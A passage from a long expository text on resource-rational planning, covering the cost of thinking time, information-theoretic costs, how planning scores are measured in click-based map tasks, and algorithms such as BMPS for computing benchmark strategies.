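and the two sides are equal only for a strategy that achieves the best rate. So the strategy with the best rate is also the one with the best score when each unit of time costs r\* points. Maximising the rate is therefore a form of subtraction, with a price that comes from the environment instead of from an experimenter.

The journey time affects the choice of strategy because it affects this price:

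| Length of the journey | Points per unit of time, one look | Points per unit of time, adaptive strategy | Price of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.875 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The adaptive strategy is better when the journey takes 4 units of time, earning 4.375 points in 5.5 units while the single look earns 3.75 points in 5. When the journey takes 1 unit, the single look is better, because the traveller gains more by starting the next trip sooner than by taking a second look. The two strategies tie when the journey takes 2 units. Each unit of time is then worth 1.25 points, which is what a useful second look adds.

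She needs the best rate to find the best strategy, but she can start with a guess and improve it by using the rate each strategy earns as the next price. With a journey of 1 unit and an initial price of 0, the adaptive strategy is best and earns 1.75 points per unit of time. At a price of 1.75, a single look is best and earns 1.875. A single look is still best at a price of 1.875, so she has found the best strategy.

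Subtracting a fixed cost and maximising the rate of reward can favour different strategies when every reward increases. Adding 10 points to every reward doesn't change the ranking of strategies when λ is fixed. But if the traveller maximises her rate and the journey takes 4 units of time, the same addition makes looking once better than the adaptive strategy, at 2.75 points per unit of time against 2.61. If every reward rises by 20 points instead, she does best to set off without looking, at 5 points per unit, because looking delays a trip that is now worth a lot whichever route she takes.

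The right calculation depends on what happens when she finishes early. If she has a fixed amount of time and can take as many trips as will fit, she should maximise the rate. If she has a fixed number of trips, as in most planning experiments, finishing early only gives her free time. The cost of thinking then depends on what she would do with that time, which the experimenter usually doesn't know.

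### Deadlines and rising costs

If λ is constant, the tenth operation costs as much as the first. With a noon deadline, however, thinking may cost nothing until noon and be useless afterwards.

Even so, a limited budget of thinking creates a price. Suppose the traveller has ten trips to plan and a fixed number of free looks to share among them. If she has eight looks, a ninth would add 3.75 points by letting her look once on a trip she would otherwise plan blindly. If she has twelve, she can look once on every trip and has two left for second looks, so a thirteenth would add about 1.25 points. If she has twenty, a further look is worthless. Economists call the value of one more unit of a limited resource its *shadow price*. Nobody charges it, but a planner who treats it as the cost of a look will share out her looks sensibly.

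Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, describe a model by Ortega and Braun in which a planner doesn't know the cost of further deliberation, and her deliberation may end at any moment. She has good reason to begin with the operations that help most, because she may not get to the others.

The world can also change while she thinks. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) studies artificial agents that face this problem. At each decision, the agent either reacts at once or chooses how many time steps to spend planning while the environment keeps changing. The only penalty for planning is that the agent must then act in a later and possibly worse situation. A single λ can't represent this well, because a minute of thought may do no harm on an empty road and a great deal at a junction.

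Thinking may also become more unpleasant as it goes on. In *Pause before action*, Shirasuna, Kagawa and Honda (2025) simulated people judging whether more than half the squares in a grid were black, with up to 150 adjustments to each estimate. When thinking had no cost, the best time to stop on the harder grids was after 95 adjustments on average. When the cost rose steadily, reaching half the value of the best achievable accuracy by the last adjustment, it was after 23. The exact number follows from the assumed cost, so it is not evidence about people.

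Shirasuna and colleagues then tested 123 people, making some of them wait before the options appeared. Waits of 1 second and 2.5 seconds both improved accuracy, but people found the longer wait more irritating. The researchers recommend the shorter one, which is sensible if irritation matters at all, but they did not measure how much irritation a correct answer is worth. A hospital checking scans might accept a little more irritation for a small gain in accuracy.

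### Whether people think longer when it pays

If people weigh the value of thinking against its cost, they should spend more time on decisions where thought helps more, and less when time is short. Online chess is a good place to test this because players lose if their clock runs out, and time spent on one move leaves less for later ones.

Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, analysed about 25,000 moves from two common positions on the website Lichess. They used a chess program to estimate the benefit of thinking, comparing the move it chose after a very shallow search with the move it chose after a deep one. In one position both searches gave the same move, so thinking had no benefit. In the other, the deeper search found a move that raised the estimated chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. The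 researchers call this difference the value of computation, although it doesn't subtract the cost of computation.

Players thought longer in games with more time on the clock, and the increase was much steeper in the position where thinking helped. Extra time improved their moves there, up to a point, but made no difference in the other position. Weaker players gained most from slower games, while stronger players already found good moves in the fastest ones.

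These results match the direction the theory predicts, but we can't tell from them whether the players thought for the right amount of time without knowing what a second was worth later in the game. The comparison also rests on only two positions, which may differ in other ways. Players also choose which speed to play at, and people who enjoy fast chess may think differently from people who avoid it. Kuperwajs and colleagues found much the same pattern using the time left on the clock instead of the speed of the game, although players partly control that too.

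More thinking can also fail to improve decisions. Kuperwajs and colleagues summarise an experiment with a simpler board game, four-in-a-row, in which the researchers set the time limit per move. People planned further ahead when they had more time, but they did not play better, possibly because they also overlooked more. Measuring only how far ahead they planned would have wrongly suggested that their play had improved.

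A short thinking time is just as easy to misread. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares people with *reasoning models*, language models that work through a problem at length before answering. Someone who quickly gives up on a hard problem and gets it wrong may have judged, correctly, that further work was unlikely to help. By the standard of resource-rationality, she may have done better than someone who worked for an hour and also failed. Even when another step has the same expected gain in accuracy for a person and a model, its value could differ, since the person has to consider her time and effort.

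*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* proposes measuring the value of further thinking by randomly assigning computation budgets while keeping the model and the problem the same. If accuracy rises with the budget, the extra computation helps on average. The same design would also help in studies of chess players, because they would no longer choose their own time pressure. But it would measure only the benefit of thinking longer, and the researcher would still have to decide how much benefit would justify an extra minute.

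### Charging for information instead of operations

Counting operations requires a list of the steps a mind can take, and often nobody knows what those steps are. The main alternative charges a planner for how far her choices depart from what she would do without thinking. Sweeney and colleagues review a family of such theories. Written in terms of returns, the quantity to maximise is

expected return − (1/γ) × Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a) ln( π(a) / π<sub>0</sub>(a) )

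Here π<sub>0</sub>(a) is the probability that she takes action a by default, for example out of habit, and π(a) is the probability after deliberation. The sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero if deliberation changes nothing. It is measured in *nats*, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. The parameter γ, called the *precision*, sets the cost of information at 1/γ points per nat.

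Suppose the traveller expects 5 points from the coast road and 0 from the mountain road, and by default takes each half the time. If she always takes the coast road, she departs from the default by 0.69 nats. At a price of 5 points per nat, that costs her 3.47 points, leaving 1.53. She does better to take the coast road 73% of the time. Her expected return falls to 3.66 points, but the information cost falls to 0.55 points, leaving 3.10. At a price of 1 point per nat, she should take the coast road more than 99% of the time.

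This theory predicts that people will sometimes choose the worse option, and that they will do so less often when more is at stake. A theory that measures the cost of thinking by the number of operations predicts that people will always take the option that looks best when they stop planning. Researchers who use it have to add randomness in choice separately, as Felso did.

A variant of the theory measures the cost of thinking as the *mutual information* between a person's situation and her actions, which is how closely her actions depend on her situation. The cost is zero for someone who takes the same road in every situation, however unusual the road. If there are four equally likely situations and each calls for a different road, the cost of always choosing correctly is 1.39 nats, or two bits. Sweeney and colleagues show that the average departure from a fixed default equals this mutual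 information plus a penalty for any mismatch between the default and the person's overall behaviour. The penalty vanishes as the default adjusts to match that behaviour.

Information cost differs greatly from a count of operations, even in the two-route example. Taking a single look, always looking twice and following the adaptive strategy all end in a definite choice. If the default is to take each route half the time, all three have an information cost of 0.69 nats, although they use 1, 2 and 1.5 looks on average. Information cost therefore doesn't reflect the half a look that the adaptive strategy saves compared with always looking twice. The single look also has a lower return at the same information cost, so it always ranks below the other two, which is wrong when the cost per look is high.

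Savage's bet on a remote digit of π is an even clearer case. With ten digits to choose from and no initial preference, naming the right one has an information cost of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, whether it is the third digit or the trillionth, although the trillionth takes vastly more calculation. An information cost measures how specific the answer is, and very specific answers can be anywhere from easy to almost impossible to find.

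Counting operations leaves out the difficulty of acting against habit. Imagine a commuter who has moved house and must turn left where she has turned right for ten years. She knows the way, so her planning cost is zero, yet the new turn takes some effort for the first few weeks. An information cost includes this effort because it measures how far her action departs from a default, in this case her old habit. The cost falls as the new route becomes a habit.

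Sweeney and colleagues favour active inference, and they count it as an advantage that the theory expresses both utility and the cost of processing information in nats. This gives the two a common unit but does not determine the price of information. Someone still has to find γ, and fitting it to a person's choices raises the same problem as fitting λ. If she chooses almost at random, the fitted price will be high and her behaviour will look reasonable.

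The choice between the two costs depends partly on what a researcher can observe. If only people's final choices are visible, an information cost has the advantage of not requiring a theory of how people made them. If an experiment records each look, counting operations can distinguish a traveller who looked only in the right place from one who looked everywhere and reached the same decision.

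## How a person's score is measured

To calculate a person's RR-score, researchers have to count her planning operations, which they can't do from the route she chose. In one planning task with only eight possible routes, people could use more than 2.7 billion different sequences of planning operations before choosing. Researchers can ask people to describe their thoughts, but these descriptions can be incomplete or inaccurate (Jain, Callaway and colleagues, 2022, *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies*). Researchers therefore usually use a task in which people have to click to see each reward, so that they can count the person's clicks.

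### A map with hidden rewards

The idea comes from *Mouselab*, a method psychologists used in the 1980s to study simpler choices. They showed people a table of gambles on a computer screen, with the prizes and probabilities covered, and recorded which cells people uncovered before choosing. Mouselab doesn't suit planning because choosing one gamble has no effect on later choices (Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder, 2021, *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies*). *Mouselab-MDP* (Callaway, Lieder and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduced a version with a map, on which each move determines where a person can go next.

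In a common version, the participant moves a spider through a web with twelve locations. She can first go left, up or right. The second step continues in the same direction, and at the third she turns one way or the other, so there are six three-step routes. Every location holds a gain or a loss, which is hidden at first. She can click on a location to reveal its value for a fee, and the value then stays on the screen. She receives the gain or loss only if she moves the spider there, whether or not she has clicked on it. She may click as often as she likes until she makes her first move.

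Each part of the metalevel MDP has a counterpart in this task. The belief state consists of the values on the screen and the known probabilities for the locations still covered. A click is a planning operation, the fee is λ, and the first move is the decision to stop. In the experiment with rewards of −10, −5, +5 and +10, Callaway and colleagues compare a click to thinking about a possible destination and judging how enjoyable it would be to go there. Their participants practised and took a quiz on the rules, then planned routes on 30 maps. They had to spend at least seven seconds on each map, so they could not finish the experiment sooner by rushing.

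### From one map to a score

Suppose a participant clicks on the first location to the left and finds −5. She then clicks on the first location above the centre, which holds +10, and on one of the two end locations beyond it, which holds +5. She stops and takes the route through the +10 and the +5. The location between them, which she never clicked on, turns out to hold −10.

Consul and colleagues subtract the fees from the rewards that a person collects. Someone who collects 10, −10 and 5 points and is charged 3 points in fees scores 10 − 10 + 5 − 3 = 2 points. Heindrich and colleagues instead subtract the fees from the expected reward of the chosen route, given what the person had seen when she chose it. If she had not seen the location that held −10, it counts as 0, the average value of an unseen location, and she scores 10 + 0 + 5 − 3 = 12 points.

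If the unseen location had held +10, she would have scored 22 points by the first method and still 12 by the second, even though her planning was the same. Both methods give the same score on average, as in the two-route example, but the second removes the effect of luck at locations she didn't check.

This luck can be considerable even over a whole experiment. A person who never clicks has a true score of 0, and the second method always gives her exactly that. Her average from collected rewards over 30 maps, however, has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. About one in six such people would therefore average more than 2.5 points, which is over a quarter of the optimal strategy's 9.33.

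Expected rewards are even more useful when checking a reward gives only an estimate of it, as in Heindrich and colleagues' task of planning a flight across 60 airports. Rewards at the farthest airports have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20 points, and a typical estimate has an error of about 14. If the first estimate for such an airport is 30 points, the screen shows an expected reward of 20, and the true reward still has a standard deviation of about 11.5. A score based on collected rewards would therefore depend partly on luck, even at airports the person had checked. The expected rewards come from the researchers' model of the task, so participants can't raise their scores by being optimistic.

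Neither method removes luck in what the clicks reveal. Someone who finds +10 with her first click will probably score better than someone who finds −10, even if both follow the same strategy. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving everyone the same maps and running the benchmark strategy on those maps too. On one type of map, Consul and colleagues' best strategy averaged 51 points over 5,000 random maps but 41 on the five that people had to solve. Comparing those people with the 5,000-map average would have made their shortfall look ten points larger.

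A third approach removes luck from the score by grading a person's strategies instead of their results. Jain and colleagues listed 79 planning strategies after inspecting people's clicks by hand. Their program infers which of these a person most probably used on each map, allowing for the tendency to repeat the previous strategy. They graded each strategy by its average score on 100,000 simulated maps. However, a person who follows a good strategy carelessly gets the same grade as someone who follows it perfectly. The list captures much, but far from all, of what people did. On maps where all locations had the same range of rewards, the best-fitting strategies gave people's clicks an average probability of 0.50, compared with 0.09 for random clicking.

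The average score of a group also depends on whom the researchers leave out. Callaway and colleagues excluded 9 of 60 participants, who either did not click during training, as they had been told to, or failed the quiz. Excluding them is reasonable if they misunderstood the task, but never clicking is also a poor planning strategy. If all nine had been included with scores of 0, the group's average would have been 5.56 points instead of 6.54.

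### Percentages need a meaningful zero

Researchers often report an average score as a percentage of the optimal strategy's score, because the score alone doesn't show how well people did relative to what was possible. Here, the average of 6.54 points is 70% of the optimal strategy's score. Because the rewards average zero, a person who sets off without planning can expect 0 points, so the percentage measures how much of the possible gain from planning people achieved. It leaves out the 50 points that each participant started with, because adding a constant to both scores would change the percentage, as it did for the two routes.

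In another of Consul and colleagues' experiments, people averaged −80 points and the best strategy averaged 41 on the same maps. Dividing people's score by the best strategy's gives −195%, which is meaningless. Every route on these maps passed a location with a one in ten chance of a 1,500-point loss, or −150 points on average, and ended at a destination worth 50 points on average. The other locations averaged zero, so acting without planning would average −150 + 50 = −100 points. People scored about 20 points more than that, and the best strategy scored 141 more. If the maps they saw were typical, people achieved about 14% of the possible gain.

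Jain and colleagues instead score the worst strategy on their list 0 and the best 1. Not planning scores 0.13 on one type of map, 0.28 on another and 0 on a third. A strategy that achieved half the possible gain from planning would score 0.57, 0.64 and 0.50 respectively. Adding an even worse strategy to the list would raise the score of every other strategy except the best.

A high percentage can be easy to reach even when the zero point is sensible. In a planning task without clicks, people earned 75% of the possible reward, where random choices would earn nothing (Callaway, Yu and Mattar, 2024, *Revealing human planning strategies with eye tracking*). Always moving to the best next location, without considering later steps, would have earned 73%. It therefore helps to report a simple rule's score alongside people's scores.

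### Judging the clicks themselves

Callaway and colleagues also calculated the value of computation (VOC) of each choice people made while planning, because the share of the optimal score doesn't show where a person's planning went wrong. They compared each choice's VOC with the highest VOC available at that moment, and call the ratio the *rationality quotient*. For example, a person who stops planning when a click would have been worth 3 points gets none of those 3 points.

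The quotient has to compare totals or averages because the ratio for a single choice is undefined when stopping is best and the highest VOC is zero. The quotient can be much higher than the person's share of the optimal score. Suppose that the best click has a VOC of 9 points at the start, 7 after one click, 5 after two and 3 after three. A person makes the best click three times and then stops too early. She loses 3 of the 9 points she could have gained, so she gets 67% of the optimal score. Her quotient is (9 + 7 + 5 + 0) / (9 + 7 + 5 + 3) = 87.5%. The VOC of each click includes the benefit of the good clicks that could follow it, so the same benefit is counted several times and her one mistake looks small. This may partly explain why Callaway and colleagues' participants had a quotient of 86.8% while earning 70% of the optimal score.

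Both measures depend on λ. When researchers replaced the fee with a three-second delay, they no longer had a fixed λ, so they compared each person with the best strategy that makes the same number of clicks on average. The highest possible return for each average number of clicks forms a curve called the *reward–effort frontier*. In the earlier two-route example, the frontier rises from 0 points with no looks to 3.75 with one look and 4.375 with one and a half, then stays flat. Its slope is 3.75 points per look at first and then 1.25, and the best strategy changes at these two values of λ. Researchers can therefore trace the frontier by computing the optimal strategy for many values of λ, without deciding which one applies to a particular person.

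A person's distance below the frontier shows how many points she lost by looking in the wrong places. In the experiment with delays, the average was 0.92 points. A few people may end up above the frontier, since anyone can be lucky over 25 maps. But the distance doesn't show whether a person planned too much or too little. For example, someone who never looks is exactly on the frontier, because no strategy can earn more without looking.

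The simplest check is to count how often a person does what the benchmark strategy would have done in the same belief state. This measure of agreement includes the decision to stop. The table shows all these measures for the two-route example at λ = 1, where a first look at either route counts as a match.

| Strategy | Score | Share of best score | Rationality quotient | Points below frontier | Agreement |
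|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never look | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| One look | 2.75 | 96% | 96% | 0 | 75% |
| Always two looks | 2.375 | 83% | 83% | 0 | 75% |
| Second look only after +10 or −10 | 2.25 | 78% | 79% | 0.625 | 50% |
| Second look only after +5 or −5 | 2.875 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Taking one look and always taking two have the same agreement, although one look scores higher. Agreement treats all mistakes as equally serious, which can be very misleading on larger maps. In Heindrich and colleagues' experiment, people who had trained with a tutoring program scored about as well as the benchmark strategy, yet only 32% of their looks matched it. Their most common mistake was to check too many possible destinations. Each look deducted only about 0.05 points, so twenty unnecessary looks would lower the score by one point. Conversely, on the maps with the 1,500-point loss, a planner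 who copied every click of the best strategy except the one that checks for this loss would have high agreement but lose an average of 150 points per trip at that location.

Low agreement may not indicate a mistake, because several clicks are often equally good. On Callaway and colleagues' maps, the optimal strategy can start with either the first or second step of a route, so six first clicks are equally good. If a program picks one of them at random, a perfect planner will match it only one time in six, unless the researcher counts all six as correct.

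Agreement on when to stop can be misleadingly high, because the benchmark strategy stops once per map but may decide to continue dozens of times. A person who never stopped would agree with it almost always. Heindrich and colleagues therefore calculated agreement separately for stopping and continuing and averaged the two, which gives such a person 50%. Even so, the median was between 92% and 94% in all three of their groups, so by this measure alone the groups would have seemed to plan about equally well. Their median RR-scores differed much more, with the best group's twice as high as the worst group's.

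### Whether clicks are a good record of thought

All these measures show how well people gather information on a map. To treat them as measures of planning in general, we have to assume that people choose what to click much as they choose what to think about.

Clicking may change the thinking it is meant to record. Jain and colleagues cite a 1996 comparison of the original Mouselab with eye tracking, in which people who had to click gathered less information, and to some extent in a different order. They think the same is probably true of the planning task, but that many conclusions don't depend on it. For example, if people look further ahead when the distant rewards are larger, they would probably do so without clicks too. This is a good defence of comparisons between conditions. It is less help with a claim that people reach 70% of the optimal score, because that figure could change if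 clicking makes them plan less.

Jain and colleagues also suggest that clicking may be closer to everyday planning than eye tracking is. A traveller usually can't see how much she would enjoy a town and has to make some effort to imagine it. A display that shows every reward removes that effort, while a fee or a delay restores some of it. They propose comparing the plans people make in the click task with those they make by mental simulation alone.

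Revealed values also stay on the screen, so a participant never has to remember ten of them at once or look again for one she has forgotten. Researchers who use the task acknowledge this, and see planning without a memory load as a useful baseline for studying the effects of memory limits. But a person who scores well with the values in view might do much worse if she had to remember them.

The score also leaves out any thinking between clicks. A participant has to add up the values on each route, compare the totals and decide where to click next, but none of this adds to her planning cost. Two people who make the same clicks and take the same route get the same score, even if one takes ten seconds and the other two minutes. The task limits this problem to some extent, because the rewards are random and thinking alone can't reveal them. Jain and colleagues' software also records when each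 click happens, so researchers could include time in the planning cost. They would then have to decide how much to subtract for it, as they would for the extra costs that Felso tried to infer.

Thinking time can be measured without requiring clicks, as in the study of online chess, but it doesn't show what people thought about. Eye tracking gives more detail. Callaway and colleagues (2024) argue that requiring clicks probably leads people to use different planning strategies than they do in the real world. They showed participants 11 locations in a circle, joined by arrows, with each reward visible only while the participant looked near it. The arrows and rewards changed on every trial, and neighbouring locations weren't always connected, so people had to work out the routes. Participants had 15 seconds to plan and move.

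One objection is that eye movements show people gathering information, not planning. The researchers reply that people often do both together, as when they use a map, a calendar or a chessboard. The same reply gives some support to using clicks, since people planning a real trip spend much of their time clicking on hotels.

Eye movements showed that, before their first move, people looked at each location one step away 1.55 times on average, so they must have gone back to some of them. The click task can't show these repeat looks, because a second look takes no click and adds nothing to the cost. Looking at a reward again did not increase its influence on people's choice. The researchers tentatively suggest that people remembered the rewards reasonably well but lost track of the routes, and looked back to find their way.

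The study doesn't calculate an RR-score. To do so, researchers would have to decide how much to subtract from the expected return for each look, and which looks count as planning. The study left out 15% of looks because the person moved to that location immediately afterwards and may only have been guiding the mouse. Researchers would also need a benchmark strategy that forgets roughly as much as people do, because a planner with perfect memory would have no reason to look at anything twice.

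## How the benchmark strategy is computed

To report that people reached 70% of the optimal score, researchers first have to calculate that score by finding the best planning strategy for the task. They can do this exactly on small maps, but on larger ones they use the best strategy that an algorithm can find in a reasonable time, which may fall short of the optimum by an unknown amount. The search for such strategies is called *automatic strategy discovery*.

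### The value of each operation

A resource-rational planner performs the operation with the highest value of computation (VOC) until none is positive. For their three-step maps, Callaway and colleagues write the VOC as

VOC(b, c) = Q\*(b, c) − Q\*(b, ⊥)

Q\*(b, c) is the score a planner with beliefs b can expect from this point on if she performs operation c and then plans optimally. Q\*(b, ⊥) is the score she can expect if she stops immediately.

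The cost of later operations can decide whether planning is worthwhile. Suppose a driver knows that the inland road is worth 6 points and that the coast road passes through two towns, each worth −5 or +5 with equal probability. If she investigates the coast road, she should look at one town, and then at the other only if the first shows +5. Both towns are worth +5 one time in four, and the coast road then beats the inland road by 4 points. Investigating this way therefore gains an average of 1 point and takes an average of 1.5 looks.

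If λ is 0.8, those looks cost 1.2 points on average. The VOC of the first look is −0.2, so she should take the inland road without looking. If she subtracted only the 0.8 points for the first look, she would get +0.2 and begin a search that isn't worth its cost.

Published definitions of the value of computation (VOC) differ in how they treat cost. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway and colleagues subtract the cost of the whole optimal sequence of operations, whereas Consul and colleagues mention only the cost of c. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) leaves cost out of the VOC and describes a popular rule in which an agent stops computing once the highest VOC falls below the cost of a computation.

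### Working backwards from the last look

*Backward induction* finds Q\* exactly. It begins with the belief states in which the planner has nothing left to learn and can only stop. It then moves to the states with one look left, whose value depends on the states already solved, and continues back to the initial belief state.

In the two-route example, there are 16 belief states in which the traveller knows both routes. The value of each is the reward on the better route. One step back, she knows only route A. With λ = 1, her options are:

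| Route A shows | Expected score if she stops | If she looks at route B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 10 | 9 | Stop |
| +5 | 5 | 5.25 | Look |
| −5 | 0 | 0.25 | Look |
| −10 | 0 | −1 | Stop |

The four best values average 3.875. Subtracting 1 point for the first look leaves 2.875, the score of the adaptive strategy. The calculation finds this strategy without anyone having to suggest it.

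Backward induction becomes impractical on larger maps because each extra location multiplies the number of belief states by five. Callaway and colleagues used it for maps of twelve locations, which have 244 million belief states. The smallest maps on which Consul and colleagues tested their algorithms have 36 locations and, even after rounding each reward to one of four values, about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> belief states. A computer that evaluated a million states a second would need four minutes for a twelve-location map and 460 billion years for a 36-location map.

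If the planner can look at the same location repeatedly, the number of belief states has no limit. An exact solution may still be possible if the optimal strategy always stops after a certain number of looks. Hay and colleagues prove this for a choice between an option with a known chance of success and one whose chance could be anything from 0 to 1. If each simulation of the unknown option costs c, the optimal strategy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations. At a cost of 0.01, the limit is 22 simulations, so only 276 combinations of successes and failures can occur. At a cost of 0.001, the limit is 247 simulations, which allows 30,876 combinations, and a computer can still handle that easily.

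### Looking one operation ahead

Most tasks need an approximation. The simplest is the *myopic* rule, or meta-greedy policy. For each operation, it calculates how much the plan would improve on average if the planner had to stop right after it, and subtracts the operation's cost. The planner performs the operation with the highest result and stops when no result is positive.

This amounts to evaluating every operation as if it were the last. Russell and Wefald call this the single-step assumption in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, and they show that it does not hold in general. Even so, their Othello program used the assumption and soundly beat a program using alpha-beta search, a standard method for such board games. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, but Russell and Wefald's examined significantly fewer of them.

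The myopic rule gives the optimal strategy at every value of λ in the two-route example, but it fails on the coast road. Finding one good town raises the coast road's expected value to only 5 points, below the inland road's 6, so a single look can never change the driver's plan. The rule therefore assigns no benefit to looking at either town, and she sets off inland however small λ is. At λ = 0.2, she loses 0.7 points per trip by not looking.

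The myopic rule can stop planning too early but not too late. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever it would perform an operation, the optimal strategy would also go on planning, though perhaps with a different operation. They also prove that stopping is optimal if the myopic rule would stop now and in every belief state that could follow. The coast road doesn't meet this condition, because once the first town has shown +5, the myopic rule would look at the second.

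Hay and colleagues propose a less short-sighted alternative, the *blinkered* policy. To value a look at one option, it solves a smaller problem in which the planner may take any number of further looks, but only at that option. This would solve the coast-road problem because both towns belong to the same option. But the policy requires each look to give information about only one option, which isn't the case on most maps because a single location lies on several routes. It also takes considerably more computation than the myopic rule.

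### Mixing short-sighted and long-sighted estimates

*Bayesian metalevel policy search* (BMPS), which Callaway and colleagues introduced in *Learning to select computations*, relies on the fact that the benefit of a look lies between two quantities that are easier to calculate. It is at least the improvement from stopping right after the look, and at most the improvement from learning everything about the map. BMPS estimates the VOC as

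w<sub>1</sub> · VOI<sub>1</sub>(c, b) + w<sub>2</sub> · VPI(b) + w<sub>3</sub> · VPI<sub>sub</sub>(c, b) − w<sub>4</sub> · cost(c)

VOI<sub>1</sub> is the myopic estimate of the benefit, before subtracting the cost. VPI is the *value of perfect information* about the whole map. VPI<sub>sub</sub> is the improvement from learning only the rewards relevant to this operation, such as those on the routes through the location. The first three weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The weight on the cost, w<sub>4</sub>, can range from 1 to the maximum number of operations, because a look that leads to further looks costs more than λ.

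For the first look on the coast road, VOI<sub>1</sub> is 0 and the other two estimates are both 1 point. If w<sub>1</sub> is 0 and w<sub>4</sub> is 1.5, the formula gives 1 − 1.5λ, which is exactly right. After a first look that shows +5, all three estimates are 2 points and the true VOC is 2 − λ, but the same weights give 2 − 1.5λ. BMPS uses one set of weights for every belief state, so its estimates usually can't be exact in all of them, but they only need to be accurate enough to choose good operations.

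BMPS finds the weights using *Bayesian optimisation*. It tries one set of weights on many simulated problems, records the average score, and uses all the results so far to choose the next set. This works well here because only three weights can vary freely, while a general learning algorithm would have to search a far larger space of strategies.

Callaway and colleagues tested BMPS on three kinds of problem. One was predicting an outcome, such as a share price, from at most 29 pieces of evidence. They computed the exact VOC in every belief state and checked how well a mixture of the estimates could reproduce it. With a deduction of 0.001 points per piece of evidence, the best mixture gave most of the weight to perfect information and explained 91% of the variation. With a deduction of 0.1 points, it put all the weight on the myopic estimate and explained 100%. The myopic estimate is therefore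 a good approximation only when the deduction is large, because a small deduction makes it worthwhile to combine several operations. The strategies BMPS learned were never more than 5.2% worse than the optimum.

The second problem was to choose among two to five options after simulating them up to 24 times. BMPS averaged 0.6535 points, the optimal strategy 0.6596 and the myopic rule 0.60. BMPS therefore earned 99% of the optimal score and the myopic rule 91%. But choosing at random earns 0.5 points, so BMPS achieved 96% of the possible gain from deliberation and the myopic rule 63%. A deep Q-network, a general-purpose learning method, scored 0.58 points after five million training steps, slightly less than the myopic rule.

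In the third problem, the planner chose a route through a branching tree in which every location was worth −1 or +1. The researchers could compute the optimum for routes of two and three steps, and BMPS reached 98.4% of it. They did not attempt the exact calculation for four steps or more because it would have taken well over six hours. Averaged over routes of two to six steps, BMPS scored 0.392 points per step and the myopic rule scored 0.307. Random routes average zero, so the myopic rule's improvement over chance was more than a fifth smaller than that of BMPS.

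BMPS also works for decisions other than planning. Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, used it to approximate the best strategy for choosing among six gambles with four possible outcomes each. Each of the 24 hidden payoffs could take about a thousand values, too many for an exact solution to be practical. They repeated this for fifty versions of the task, with different stakes, fees and probabilities, and grouped the strategies' click sequences by similarity. Two groups matched rules that psychologists already knew, and two were new. One of the new rules is to look only at the payoffs for the most probable outcome and stop at the first gamble that pays enough.

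The method has two weaknesses on larger maps. The time needed to calculate the exact value of perfect information grows exponentially with the number of unknown rewards. The original formula also compares the benefit of many looks with the cost of one. Suppose every route crosses the same toll bridge. Learning the toll can't affect which route is best, but because the bridge is on every route, VPI<sub>sub</sub> for a look at it includes the value of everything the planner could learn about all of them. Consul and colleagues found that this biases BMPS towards such locations, and they corrected the formula by including the cost of all the looks that each estimate assumes.

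### Choosing a destination before a route

Consul and colleagues developed a *hierarchical* version of BMPS that chooses a destination before planning the route, as people usually do for a long journey. It first solves a small metalevel MDP in which the planner inspects only possible destinations. After choosing one, it solves another in which the planner inspects only locations on the way there. On a map with five destinations and 17 other locations leading to each, ordinary BMPS has to compare up to 90 possible inspections at every step. The hierarchical version compares at most 5 while choosing a destination and 18 while choosing a route.

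The calculation also merges locations, which saves time without changing the estimates. Two consecutive locations with no branch between them become one, whose reward is the sum of the two. Two parallel locations between the same neighbours become one with the larger of the two rewards, since the planner would choose the better location.

The algorithms were tested on maps with two to five destinations. Rewards averaged zero everywhere, but their standard deviation rose with each step, from 5 points next to the start to at least 100 at the destinations. Each look subtracted 1 point from the score. The tests compared several discovery methods with standard search algorithms, which stop when they find a route above a certain value. That value was tuned to give the search algorithms the best possible score.

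| Method | Score with two destinations | Score with five destinations |
|---|---|---|
| BMPS | 111.53 | 204.37 |
| Hierarchical BMPS | 108.79 | 206.45 |
| Myopic rule, destination first | 108.48 | 206.57 |
| Myopic rule | 107.98 | 205.40 |
| Bidirectional search | 88.59 | 154.24 |
| Backward search | 87.85 | 156.56 |
| Adaptive metareasoning policy search | 77.08 | 141.34 |
| Depth-first search | 74.99 | 143.45 |
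| Random looks | 52.73 | 101.15 |

A planner who looked only at the two destinations and went to the better one would score about 60 points. Bidirectional search, which works from both ends of the map, scores almost 30 points more, and the best discovery methods add about another 20.

The differences among the top four methods are not statistically significant. In another test on the two-destination maps, the score of hierarchical BMPS had a standard deviation of about 95 points across maps, so even an average over 5,000 maps has a standard error of 1.3 points. Hierarchical BMPS beat the plain myopic rule by only 0.8 points. The myopic rule probably does so well here because the destination rewards vary enough that a single look at one can easily change the plan. In the tree task, where every reward was −1 or +1, looks were more useful in combination, and BMPS had a clear advantage.

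Adaptive metareasoning policy search uses the myopic rule to choose what to look at but a neural network to decide when to stop. With two destinations, it scored 31 points less than the myopic rule, so learning when to stop made it much worse.

BMPS and its hierarchical version discovered the same type of strategy. This strategy looks at destinations until it finds a good enough one, then plans backwards from there, abandoning any route on which it finds a large loss. Ordinary BMPS was not required to choose a destination first, so this order is probably a feature of good planning on these maps rather than a by-product of the hierarchical method.

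The hierarchical version's main advantage is speed. On maps with five destinations, BMPS averaged 203 seconds per map, the hierarchical version took 9.3 seconds, and merging locations reduced this to 0.27 seconds. With an eight-hour limit for discovering a strategy, BMPS could handle maps of up to 36 locations, the hierarchical version with merging up to 540, and the myopic rule with the destination chosen first up to 2,520.

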